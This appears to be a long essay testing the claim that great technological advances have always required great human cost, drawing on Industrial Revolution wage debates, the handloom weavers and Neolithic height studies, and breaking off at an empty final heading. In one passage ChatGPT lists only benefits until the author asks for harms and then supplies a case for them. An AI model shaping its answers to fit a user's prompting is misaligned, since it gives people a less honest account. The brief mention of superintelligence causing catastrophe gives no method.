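# Has Great Technological Progress Always Required Great Human Cost?

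## The claim and what would show it to be true or false

Many people believe that great technological advances have always brought great human suffering, and that the advances could not have happened without it. The usual examples are farming and the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machine production that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Some people conclude that because earlier generations suffered for progress that later ones enjoy, the present generation should accept the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes. Evidence can count for or against the belief about history, but what people ought to accept is a different sort of question.

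Versions of the belief are much older than computers. In *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, a set of lectures from the 1820s, G. W. F. Hegel called history a "slaughter-bench" for the happiness of peoples and asked what purpose could account for so much sacrifice. His answer was the slow spread of the knowledge that human beings are free. He was thinking of states and peoples and hardly of machines. But he also noticed that people who look back on such misery console themselves with the thought that "what has happened could not be otherwise", and the comfort this thought gives is a reason to check it.

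In *The Future Results of British Rule in India*, an 1853 article for the *New-York Daily Tribune*, Karl Marx compared human progress to a "hideous, pagan idol" that would drink nectar only from the skulls of the slain. He also asked whether the bourgeoisie, the class that owned the factories, had ever achieved progress "without dragging individuals and people through blood and dirt". Marx thought progress would stop resembling the idol once a social revolution had brought modern industry under common control. He therefore blamed the suffering on who owned the machines, and did not claim that progress always requires it. In *The British Rule in India*, from June of the same year, he argued that if mankind could not fulfil its destiny without a social revolution in Asia, then England, whatever its crimes, was "the unconscious tool of history" in helping to bring one about. Marx went on calling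 England's actions crimes, and his reasoning implies only that the upheaval might be necessary, not that the crimes were.

David Manheim makes a current version of the claim in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the farming and industrial revolutions harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected, even though later generations gained. He cites some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives under farming, and the deaths in crowded, polluted towns under industry. To widen the sample, he asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. It listed farming, writing, ironworking, fossil-fuelled industry, and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications. When he first asked about near-term effects, it gave only benefits. It made a case for early harm in each transformation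 after he asked whether a plausible one existed. This is thin evidence, as Manheim more or less admits, and he concludes only that the net impact of technological change is "at least often and plausibly negative over the short term" and turns positive later.

Optimists draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Rikki Schlott (2026) says in the full title that history is a reminder that technology makes lives better, not worse. Michael McKenna (2026), writing in The Washington Times, lists farming, iron, ships, steam engines, vaccines and computers and concludes that each "made life better for all of us". He reasons that otherwise nobody would have adopted them.

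The reason is weak, because adoption shows that the adopters expected to gain, and the people harmed by a new technology are often not the people who chose it. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *Technological progress isn't always good*, gives the example of ships able to cross the Atlantic. The Inca never adopted them, but the people who came in those ships destroyed Inca society, so things did not work out for the Inca even in the long run.

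Still, much of the two sides' disagreement is about which people and which years to count. Manheim does not dispute the long-run gains, and McKenna concedes that every innovation since the domestication of animals has made some people far richer and more powerful than others.

### Always, required, great

One clear counterexample would disprove "always". Manheim offers vaccines, sanitation and infection control, which he thinks helped people immediately and kept helping them, and he says refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles arguably belong with them. There are two ways to defend "always", both bad. One is to count any harm at all, which makes the claim trivially true, even of bicycles. The other is to say that an advance without great human cost can't have been a great one, which makes the claim true by definition. Something close to the second happened under Manheim's post, when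 a reader objected that electricity and telecommunications had spread fairly smoothly and was told that electrification was arguable but a far smaller revolution.

Electrification is hard to dismiss that way. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whose book *The Technology Trap* (2019) the Stanford Social Innovation Review discussed, groups it with the car and the mechanised household in the "Great Leveling", a period in the United States when workers shared in the gains and a large middle class formed. Frey regards the period as an exception, but one exception is enough to disprove a claim that uses the word "always".

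Manheim explains his exceptions by saying that directly good things are good, whereas technologies that change production and coordination tend to strengthen whoever is already powerful. This leaves a narrower claim, which vaccines do not refute, that big changes in how people produce things and organise themselves usually hurt many people at first. But the claim rests on a handful of cases, and Manheim says that with so few, and so many differences between them, a person's view of what is changing this time could easily outweigh the historical pattern.

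"Required" is harder to test because it takes an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different. Historians can use burial registers and wage books to establish an accompanying cost, meaning harm that occurred alongside an advance. But they can't use those records alone to establish a necessary cost, meaning harm without which the advance would not have happened, or would have come much later. Disease in Britain's industrial towns is an example. The reader who brought up electricity also pointed out that Rome had aqueducts some fifteen hundred years earlier, and doubted that London needed to wait so long for better sewers. If that is right, the mills could have had their workers without the cholera. But if towns could pay for sewers only after the mills had made them rich, some of the deaths look closer to necessary. To decide between these, a historian has to study places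 outside London that used the same machines with more or less harm, or model how growth would have gone under other conditions.

To call a human cost "great", we need a measure and a starting point. Pay, height, length of life and hours of work need not move together, so the choice among them can decide the answer. During Engels' pause, from roughly 1790 to 1840, British output per worker appears to have grown much faster than real wages (pay adjusted for prices), which means that workers' share of output fell, but not necessarily their pay. The starting point matters as much, because a critic who blames an invention for all the misery around it includes much that was there already. Children worked before there were factories, and large cities had been deadly places since Roman times. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes a similar point about Britain's unskilled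 workers, for whom the grim 1810s were "nothing special". Even before farming, according to Yglesias, hunter-gatherers were constantly on the move, often at war with their neighbours and without useful medicine.

Even if the claim held up on all three words, it would not follow that anyone was right to impose the cost. Philosophers have long objected to sacrificing one generation for the comfort of another, and most people would condemn an experiment on unwilling patients even if it yielded knowledge that doctors could get in no other way. A harm can also be unnecessary but at least partly excusable. Londoners who died of cholera before 1854, when the physician John Snow traced the disease to its source, may have died needlessly, but officials who did not know how it spread have some excuse. Whether a cost occurred, whether progress needed it, and whether it was justified are therefore separate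 questions. People who cite past suffering as a reason to accept AI's costs usually have evidence that the suffering occurred, but assume that it was necessary and justified. If the harms accompanied the advances but were not necessary for them, history gives us reason to seek the next advance with fewer victims.

### Five kinds of human cost

"Human cost" covers at least five things. Some people lose their livelihoods. Knowable Magazine reports that as power looms took over the work of British hand weavers, their weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, unadjusted for prices. Others die building or operating the new technology, as workers did in Britain's factories. Others are forced to work. Yglesias notes that farming societies could feed full-time warriors, who pushed hunter-gatherers off good land and killed or enslaved those who stayed. Research also harms people.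 Manheim mentions an early vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus, a lung infection, that failed to protect and made the disease worse. Finally, people deliberately turn inventions into weapons. Ironworking, for example, improved armies' blades as well as farmers' ploughs.

Adding these harms into one total hides most of what helps us judge whether they were required. A loom that makes cloth more cheaply than hand weavers can is bound to reduce demand for their work, but whether they go hungry depends on what the rest of the country does for them. Deaths in a factory depend partly on the machine and partly on how much the owner spends on guarding it. Paid labourers could often have done the work of enslaved people at a higher cost, so the question there is how much slower or more expensive the advance would have been. A failed vaccine may teach researchers something they had no safe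 way of learning, or it may result from a manufacturing mistake, as when makers of polio vaccine failed to properly inactivate the virus in some batches. Weapons differ because harm is their purpose, and a plough would have worked just as well if nobody had made swords.

### Who pays and who gains

Two advances can kill the same number of people but differ in whether those who suffer also benefit. In one, workers endure ten bad years and then earn more than their parents did, while in the other, the people who suffer are dead or ruined before the gains arrive, and strangers receive them. McKenna asks who really cares whether other people get rich from an invention, provided "we will all be better off". But "all" cannot include people who die or are ruined before the gains arrive. Frey's answer is that "the short run can be a lifetime". The Inca did not benefit even in the long run.

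The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, show how a technology can prevail politically when it harms a minority and benefits most people. According to Transformer, the textile trades employed as many as a million people at the time, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands. Most of the British were not skilled textile workers, and for them the machines meant cheaper cloth. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The episode does not establish whether the weavers' losses were necessary, but it does show that a country can accept losses without the consent of the people who suffer them, so "society accepted it" would be a misleading summary. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) adds that the Luddites' real concern was who controlled the technology and what it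 did to people, which a larger national income does not address.

### Why AI might be a different case

How much this history bears on AI depends on what AI is like. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard summarises, treat AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and object to discussing it as though it were a separate species. Manheim replies that normal technologies of this size have at first hurt people for a long time, about ten thousand years for farming and closer to a hundred for industry. He offers odds of two to one that, even if superintelligence has brought a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period along the way. He also allows that the arrival of a smarter species may be a better comparison than the steam engine.

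That doubt rests on the idea of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, defines it as a mind whose thinking is far better than that of human beings "in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs have long beaten people at chess, but they don't meet this definition because they excel in only one domain. An entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, describes the two outcomes people usually have in mind. Such a system might help solve many of the world's problems, or it might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

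Extinction would change the argument because every defence of past suffering relies on people who benefit afterwards, and extinction would leave nobody to benefit. Hegel pointed to later peoples who knew they were free, Marx to a society that would inherit the railways, and the optimists point to people alive today. Others think the historical argument still holds. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, appeals to the printing press, whose consequences nobody could have foreseen.

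People also disagree about whether the danger is real enough to matter. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Rutger Bregman (2026) says he used to think that young researchers who worked on rogue AI were wasting their talent. He changed his mind because he thinks the alarmed forecasters had been right for a decade and the dismissive ones wrong. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Carissa Véliz (2026) is not persuaded by forecasts that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She wants to know who is making the prediction, what data they are using and what money they have at stake, and she calls the general record of predictions about disruptive technology abysmal. Both writers appeal to track records, but Bregman looks at particular AI forecasters while Véliz looks at forecasting in general.

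Kevin Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, another Cato commentary, rejects predictions of both doom and utopia. He expects lost jobs and years of difficult adjustment, and wants governments to run trials, measure the results and say openly when a policy has failed. Industrial countries made their factories safer in roughly this way, which works when a mistake leaves someone able to correct it.

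## Wages and output in industrialising Britain

The argument over how British workers fared in the Industrial Revolution depends largely on estimates of how much the average worker's output grew and how much the buying power of their pay grew. If output grew much faster than pay, people other than the workers received most of the gain. Nobody at the time recorded either figure for the whole country, so historians have to reconstruct both, and much of their disagreement comes from how they do it.

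### Building a real-wage series

To estimate real wages, historians work out the average money wage for each year from pay records, such as farm accounts and wage surveys. They then price the same basket of things a working family typically bought (flour, meat, fuel, rent) every year. The basket's cost relative to a starting year is the price index, and the money wage divided by the index is the real wage. If pay rises from 100 pence to 120 while the basket's cost rises from 100 pence to 110, the real wage has risen by about 9 per cent.

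Pay records survive for some trades and barely for others. *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (Clark 2005) uses the wages of building workers, who may not have fared like everyone else. Agriculture still employed 36 per cent of the workforce in 1801, but Clark's *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution* notes that the standard national index of farm pay relies heavily on estimates from other observations to fill gaps before 1824. Many records also give only a day's wage, so historians have to guess how many days people worked.

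The basket of goods used to measure prices is another source of disagreement. Clark and the economic historian Charles Feinstein built competing price indices. A third scholar, Robert Allen, judged some of Clark's price data better than Feinstein's and some worse, and when he combined the best of both, the result was much closer to Feinstein's. The choice of years also matters, because prices fluctuated while money wages changed slowly. Real wages were higher in 1821 than in 1819 simply because prices had fallen.

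### Why profits rose first

Using the most widely used series, Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while Feinstein's real-wage index rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on workers' misery. In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth. The share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to over 40 per cent, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

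Allen explains this with a model of the whole economy, adapted from one the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Output depends on land, capital (machines, houses, canals and drains) and "effective labour", the number of workers multiplied by an index of how productive technology makes them. Each year people invest part of the output, which adds to the capital, while 2.4 per cent of the old capital wears out.

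Only owners of property save in this model, because surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their profits and landlords 13.8 per cent of their rents, so that:

investment ÷ output = 0.196 × (profits ÷ output) + 0.138 × (rents ÷ output)

Capital and labour were also poor substitutes for each other. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and is zero when they must be used in fixed proportions. Allen puts it at about 0.2 for 1810. A new job in a town required housing and infrastructure as well as tools, and extra workers could not make up for a lack of these.

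If inventions speed up, as they did after 1800, effective labour grows faster, much as it would with faster population growth, and capital becomes scarce in comparison. Because little else can substitute for capital, its owners earn a higher return and take a larger share of income, while wages stagnate. But the owners save part of their gains. The formula gives investment of 6.7 per cent of output when profits and rents each take a fifth of output, and 9.2 per cent when profits take two-fifths and rents a tenth. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity.

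The model tracks the timing of the pause well, though Allen fitted it only to income shares from 1770 and 1860. When he removed the faster technical progress from the model, there was no growth and inequality did not rise. In a separate estimate without population growth, the pause disappeared and wages followed output with little delay, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many extra people.

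Allen concludes that wages rising in line with productivity "was not a viable option", since income had to move to property owners before they would save enough. Even on his account, the workers' lost decades were necessary only if we take the spending habits of the rich as fixed. At the original income shares, owners could have financed the higher rate of investment by saving 23 per cent of their income instead of 17, and wages would not have had to lag behind productivity. His equations also exclude other sources of funding, such as a government that taxed landlords and built the drains itself.

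### The case against the pause

Clark thinks workers gained the most. His later wage series rises by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and he believes output per person grew by only 29 per cent in the century from 1760, compared with 73 per cent in older estimates. Allen replies that wage growth pauses even with Clark's prices, though less markedly. He also thinks Clark understates output growth by setting its starting level too high. Clark's estimate of property income in 1801 draws on rents from new leases, which in a period of inflation are higher than the average rent on all existing leases. Three writers of the time put national income at between £204 million and £243 million, close to the older estimate of £232 million that Clark rejects. Allen's argument about output is more convincing than Clark's, but the course of wages is less settled.

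Nicholas Crafts challenges Allen on different grounds in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), a working paper that became a journal article in 2022. He keeps Allen's pay data but replaces the output data with newer estimates. He also corrects Allen's well-known comparison of output per worker and real wages: output per worker rose by 39 per cent, not 46, by Allen's own method, and real wages rose by 18 per cent, not 12, by Allen's own price index. These corrections narrow the gap from 34 percentage points to 21.

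His larger objection concerns prices. Labour's share of national income is the total wage bill divided by the value of everything the country produces:

labour's share = (w × L) ÷ (p × Y) = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

In this formula, w is the money wage, L is the number of workers, Y is the quantity of output and p is the price of that output. This price differs from a cost-of-living index, which tracks the prices of what workers buy.

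An invented example shows how the choice of prices affects measured wages. A mill worker makes 20 yards of cloth a week, which sell at 10 pence a yard, and earns 100 pence, half the value of the cloth. Some years later, with a better machine, the worker makes 25 yards. The price of cloth has fallen to 8.8 pence, so the week's cloth sells for 220 pence, and the worker earns 110, still half. Measured in the price of cloth, pay has risen by a quarter (110 ÷ 0.88 = 125), as much as output. But food and rent have gone up by 10 per cent, so measured in consumer prices, pay has not risen at all (110 ÷ 1.10 = 100). This can make it look as if the employer kept the gain from higher output, when it went to buyers of cloth through lower prices, and to food sellers and landlords through higher ones.

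Crafts's figures for Britain show a milder version of the same pattern. The first three columns below are indexed to 100 in 1770, and the last two give labour's percentage share of national income.

| Year | Output per worker | Pay in consumer prices | Pay in output prices | Labour's share, Crafts | Labour's share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
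| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2 | 44.4 |

Between 1770 and 1860 profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 per cent of national income, while land rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. These figures suggest that capitalists gained mostly at the expense of landowners, not workers. Workers' living standards still rose slowly, by less than 12 per cent in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts argues that this was because there were few gains to share. Steam engines supplied only about 165,000 horsepower in 1830, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers.

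Population also grew fast, at 1.13 per cent a year between 1770 and 1820. The pre-industrial economy could have supported growth of a little under 0.5 per cent without a fall in wages. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, uses the earlier relationship between population and wages to estimate that the extra people would once have cut real wages by about a quarter. He therefore suggests that slow wage growth may count as a good outcome. That is fair if the population would have grown as much without industry, but we cannot tell that from wage data.

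The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) extends Crafts's argument. It argues that employers paid reasonably fair wages, and that war and high tariffs on imported grain made food expensive: "The villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines." If so, much of the hardship accompanied technological progress but was not necessary for it. Mechanised spinning did not depend on a wheat tariff, and Parliament could have repealed the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices up, long before it did in 1846.

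Food prices are only part of the explanation, though. Crafts stresses that the prices of British exports such as cotton cloth fell rapidly. By 1840 Britain had to export about 1.8 times as much as in 1801 to pay for the same imports, so foreign customers received some of the benefit of British machines. Allen treats war and tariffs as incidental because his model reproduces the pause without them. But he fitted the model to a fall in labour's share that does not appear in Crafts's figures, so its success is weak evidence against the food-price explanation.

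### The handloom weavers

Some workers lost nearly everything, whatever happened to the average worker. The best-documented are the handloom weavers, whose history Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) reconstruct in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Weavers at first benefited greatly from mechanisation. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early eighteenth century and about 300 by 1795, and the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers. In the good years before 1800, by some accounts, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for four days' work. Former spinners became weavers, and economists began to assume that new machinery would always create work for the people it displaced.

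Then weavers' pay collapsed. By 1820 a week's earnings bought less than half what they had bought in 1806. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy by spending a whole week's income on one of them, and averaged the four. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 in 1818–25. The weavers who gave evidence were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

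Crowding in the trade probably explains a good part of the early fall in handloom weavers' pay, since the power loom cannot account for all of it. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were falling soon after 1800, when a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, against some 240,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820 even as their pay fell. After 1820 the power loom mattered much more. By the mid-1820s it worked up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. Handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 99 pence in 1820 to 75 by 1830, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left.

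The historian David Landes thought handloom weavers stayed in their trade so long out of obstinacy, since many would not give up their independence for the discipline of a factory. Acemoglu and Johnson accept this in part but point out that the weavers had few other places to go. In 1820, factories employed only about 11,000 weavers and often preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The factory wage had also lost about a tenth of its purchasing power since 1806.

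In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machines did not reduce employers' need for workers. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* withdrawing that opinion, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably helped to change his mind. They argue that wages depend on what one more worker adds to output, which can fall even while average output per worker rises. Mechanised spinning had raised the value of weavers because the yarn still had to be woven by hand. When the power loom arrived, spinning was already mechanised, and no neighbouring trade was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers.

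Acemoglu and Johnson also blame politics. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Factory owners, meanwhile, agreed not to hire people who had quit a local rival. Acemoglu and Johnson write that the machines that replaced workers and the harsh regime in the mills "were choices." They have a strong case about the regime, because later factories ran without such long hours. They have less evidence that the machines were a choice. Railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work after about 1850, but this does not show that anyone in 1810 could have built a loom that made cloth cheaply and raised weavers' pay.

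The Economist plays down the Luddites and the farm labourers who later smashed threshing machines, noting that strikes and wrecking are very old and that riots were rarer in the early 1800s than later in the century, when wages were rising. But the number of riots is not evidence of what the rioters were angry about. Crafts, on whom The Economist relies, accepts research linking the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32 to the spread of threshing machines, which had wiped out many labourers' winter earnings. He calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers "devastating", but also notes that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846. These were mostly different people from those who had lost their trades.

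### Longer hours and working children

A wage series can make people look better off when they are only working more. The economic historian Joachim Voth argued that the working year lengthened during industrialisation. If a labourer's yearly earnings rose by 12 per cent while the working year grew from 250 days to 280, daily pay did not rise. Allen did not adjust for this, and says that some of the productivity growth he reports may come from extra work.

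Longer hours also complicate the most optimistic estimates. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016) collected the pay of men on annual contracts, so they did not have to guess the number of working days. They argue that series based on day wages underestimate the industrial working year, and therefore yearly income. In a later version of their series, real earnings rise by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, nearly three times Feinstein's figure. But they attribute growth to an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more, and a family that gave up its rest days to earn more gained less than the rise in its income because it lost the rest.

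The wage series mostly follow adult men and largely leave out children's work. Jane Humphries has documented a surge in child labour among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Children had already wound bobbins and checked cloth at home, but there, as the historian E. P. Thompson wrote, the family was together and could at least choose when to eat. In a mill, the employer set the hours until the Factory Acts began to limit them for children. The move from home to mill appears as a gain in household budgets that include a child's mill wages. Wages also do not measure illness and early death, for which skeletons and burial records are better evidence.

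### The same history in arguments about AI

Wage and output data show roughly who gained and when. Capitalists gained relative to landlords, most workers saw little improvement before the 1820s or 1830s, and handloom weavers fared far worse than average. But the data cover only what happened, so they are not enough to determine whether Britain could have had the same machines with cheaper bread, legal unions or relief for the weavers. People who cite this history in arguments about AI often write as though they were.

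Sarah O'Connor (2026) observes, in a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, that debates about the past often stand in for debates about the future. One good example comes from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* criticises James Pethokoukis, an optimist about technology, for accepting that British wages stagnated while productivity rose and for fearing that a similar delay would turn people against AI. ITIF replies that labour's share of income hardly changed and that productivity grew slowly. Both points have good support in Crafts's work, but neither means that workers waited less time for better living standards, because Crafts explains the wait by slow productivity growth.

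The Economist argues that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, since unemployment in industrialising Britain generally remained modest. This may well be right, but the weavers' ruin would hardly have appeared in unemployment figures, because they kept their looms and worked longer for less. By the 1830s they worked perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, treats the weavers' experience as a warning and argues that workers will share in AI's gains only if it creates new tasks for them and they have the power to bargain.

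The wage recovery in Allen's model may not happen with AI. In Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will Engels' Pause Happen Again?", 2026), Li Jia and Zhang Dandan note that modern capital markets can raise money much faster than Victorian mill owners could, so a shortage of capital need not last for decades. But wages recovered in the model because machines needed workers, so more machines made each worker more valuable. AI can also do the work itself. Li and Zhang warn that where companies use AI mainly to perform existing tasks more cheaply, it may mostly replace workers, and further investment would then not help wages recover as it did in Britain.

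## What skeletons, heights and death records show

Researchers use adult height as a rough record of childhood conditions and age at death as a measure of how dangerous a place was. The first farmers earned no wages, and wages can mislead about industrial towns, where a family might earn more than its relatives in the country but lose more of its children.

Adult height reflects childhood food and health because growth takes energy. A child who goes hungry or keeps fighting off infections grows more slowly, and if this lasts long enough, the adult ends up shorter. Genes account for about 80 per cent of the variation in height between individuals within many modern populations. But a large population's genes change slowly unless people move in from elsewhere, so when average height drops within a few generations, it is reasonable to suspect worse food or more disease. Adult height data leave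 out people who died before they grew up, and they don't reflect hardship that began in adulthood, such as a weaver being ruined at thirty.

### The height of the first farmers

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East and later spread to Europe. Archaeologists have long believed that it made people smaller. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a review article, cites fourteen analyses that found declining height in places as far apart as Africa, Asia and the Americas, but also mentions regions where height held steady or rose. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation: early farmers ate a narrower range of food, faced a greater risk of famine, and caught more infections because they lived in settled villages. Some studies of western Europe put the drop at around 10 cm.

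Ancient DNA has complicated this account. Much of Europe's population changed as farming spread, and the newcomers may have carried genes for a different height. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions by studying both in the same skeletons. They sampled 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, including 23 from before farming and 46 from the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers. They estimated each person's height from the long bones. From the DNA they calculated a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in living Europeans. They then calculated how far each person's estimated height fell above or below the height predicted from the score.

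The people from before farming were on average 1.96 cm taller than predicted from their genes, and the early farmers were 1.87 cm shorter, a gap of about 3.8 cm. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time. Allowing for their genes, later people were taller than the first farmers by 1.95 cm in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm in the Iron Age.

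This is suggestive, but the score explained only 8 per cent of the variation in height, so it could have missed much of the genetic difference between foragers and farmers. When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and the probability of getting it by chance rose to 12 per cent. They regard this as an overcorrection because the two measures count some of the same genes. The later recovery in height also nearly disappears with the adjustment, which makes the first farmers only 0.38 cm shorter than the people of later periods, instead of 2.21 cm. Europeans may have grown taller because life improved or because taller people moved in. Herders from the steppe began spreading across Europe four or five thousand years ago and may have brought genes for height.

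A larger study, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025), compared the thigh bones and DNA of 659 people from across western Eurasia. It found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes explained at least part of the difference. *Human evolution* (Rubio Araúna, 2025), a commentary on the study, attributes the decline mainly to ancestry. The study is better evidence than the 2022 paper because it has nearly four times as many skeletons, and it makes the old figure of 10 cm hard to defend as a measure of hunger and illness.

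Food still seems to have mattered. Micó Pérez and colleagues also found that ancient people with a gene variant for digesting milk in adulthood were roughly a centimetre taller (a fifth of a standard deviation). The variant has no such association with height today. One plausible reason is that ancient diets were poor enough for the extra milk to help. *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe* (Uzoigwe, 2026) suggests that these diets were short of vitamin D, which farmers got less of from their food and could not make from winter sunlight in most of Europe.

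Customs as well as crops may have affected height. Scimex's *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people* describes research by Samantha Cox and colleagues on 1,535 people who lived between 8,000 and 6,000 years ago. Genes and diet alone could not explain the differences in their height. In north-central Europe, women were short even though their genetic scores for height matched the men's, and the researchers suspect that communities took better care of boys.

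### The osteological paradox

Skeletons also carry marks of childhood illness, such as pitted bone in the eye sockets and grooves in the teeth where enamel stopped forming for a time. Early farmers tend to have more of these marks than foragers. This could mean that the farmers were sicker, but the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues pointed out in 1992 that it could also mean they were healthier. They called this problem the osteological paradox.

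Bone reacts slowly to disease, so only people who survive an illness for a while end up with marks on their skeletons. If the same infection reached two villages, frail children in the first might die within days and leave skeletons that look healthy, while stronger children in the second might live with the disease for months or years, long enough for it to mark their bones. An archaeologist who only counted marks would wrongly conclude that the second village was the unhealthy one.

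Cemeteries are also a biased sample of the living. *From Optimism to Opportunity*, a review of research on the paradox, notes that the frailest people at any age are the most likely to die, so the skeletons of ten-year-olds come disproportionately from the least healthy ten-year-olds.

Population growth also lowers the average age at death in a cemetery, even when people live as long as before. If half of the children born in a village die at the age of two and the other half at fifty, life expectancy at birth is 26. If births double over 48 years, the village will bury two toddlers for every fifty-year-old, and the average age at death in its cemetery will be 18, although each child's chances of survival have not changed. Because populations grew after people took up farming, a low average age in farmers' graves is weak evidence that farming shortened lives.

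The marks on the skulls in the 2022 sample are weak evidence. Marciniak and colleagues had 58 skulls complete enough to check for three kinds of mark, but only five belonged to people from before farming, too few for a comparison. At least one mark appeared on 14 of the 18 Neolithic skulls, but also on 12 of the 13 Bronze Age skulls, even though height had largely recovered by then. People with marks were less than a centimetre shorter than their genes predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

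Even if people did become shorter, their lives may not have become worse in every way. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, suggests that early farmers' bodies may have put less energy into growth than foragers' bodies did, and more into fighting disease and having children. Women had babies at shorter intervals, and the population grew. We cannot tell from their height whether shorter women with more children were worse off.

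### Recruits, prisoners and British heights

The evidence on height in industrial Britain comes mainly from institutions that measured people, above all the army and the prisons. These records suggest that people born in the second and third quarters of the nineteenth century grew up shorter, as Davenport (2020) notes in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, citing Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory. American records show the same pattern. Economists call it the "industrialization puzzle" because average heights apparently fell while incomes grew. Many concluded that industrial life was damaging children's health in ways that wages did not reveal.

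Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, doubt that people became shorter at all. Britain's army relied on volunteers, and a man's decision to enlist depended on what else he could earn. Taller men tended to be healthier and to have better prospects in civilian work. Suppose that half of the men in a town are 170 cm tall and half are 164 cm. In a slump both groups enlist equally, and the average recruit measures 167 cm. Then business picks up, and only one tall man enlists for every three short ones. The average recruit now measures 165.5 cm, although nobody in the town has become shorter. A similar problem affects prison records if the people who turn to crime in good times are poorer and less healthy than those who do so in bad times. Falling heights in army or prison records could therefore reflect a better labour market.

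Adults born in the same year should have the same average height whether the army measures them at 25 or at 30, since they have stopped growing. If the average depends on the year of measurement, the kind of person entering the sample must have changed. In *Caveat Lector*, the economists Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz applied a test of this sort to records of prisoners, freed slaves and college students, and found selection bias in every sample. Bodenhorn and colleagues also reviewed more than 150 studies and found that the decline in average height appeared mainly in samples of people who had selected themselves or been singled out.

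The test can detect bias but does not necessarily correct it, so some of the decline may be real. Conscript records are a useful check because they include men who would never have volunteered. French and Swedish conscripts grew taller more or less steadily through the nineteenth century, even though death rates among small children in both countries were higher in the middle decades. Britain was more industrial than either country, so its people could have fared worse, but the British height series are too doubtful to establish that they did.

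### Deaths in the towns

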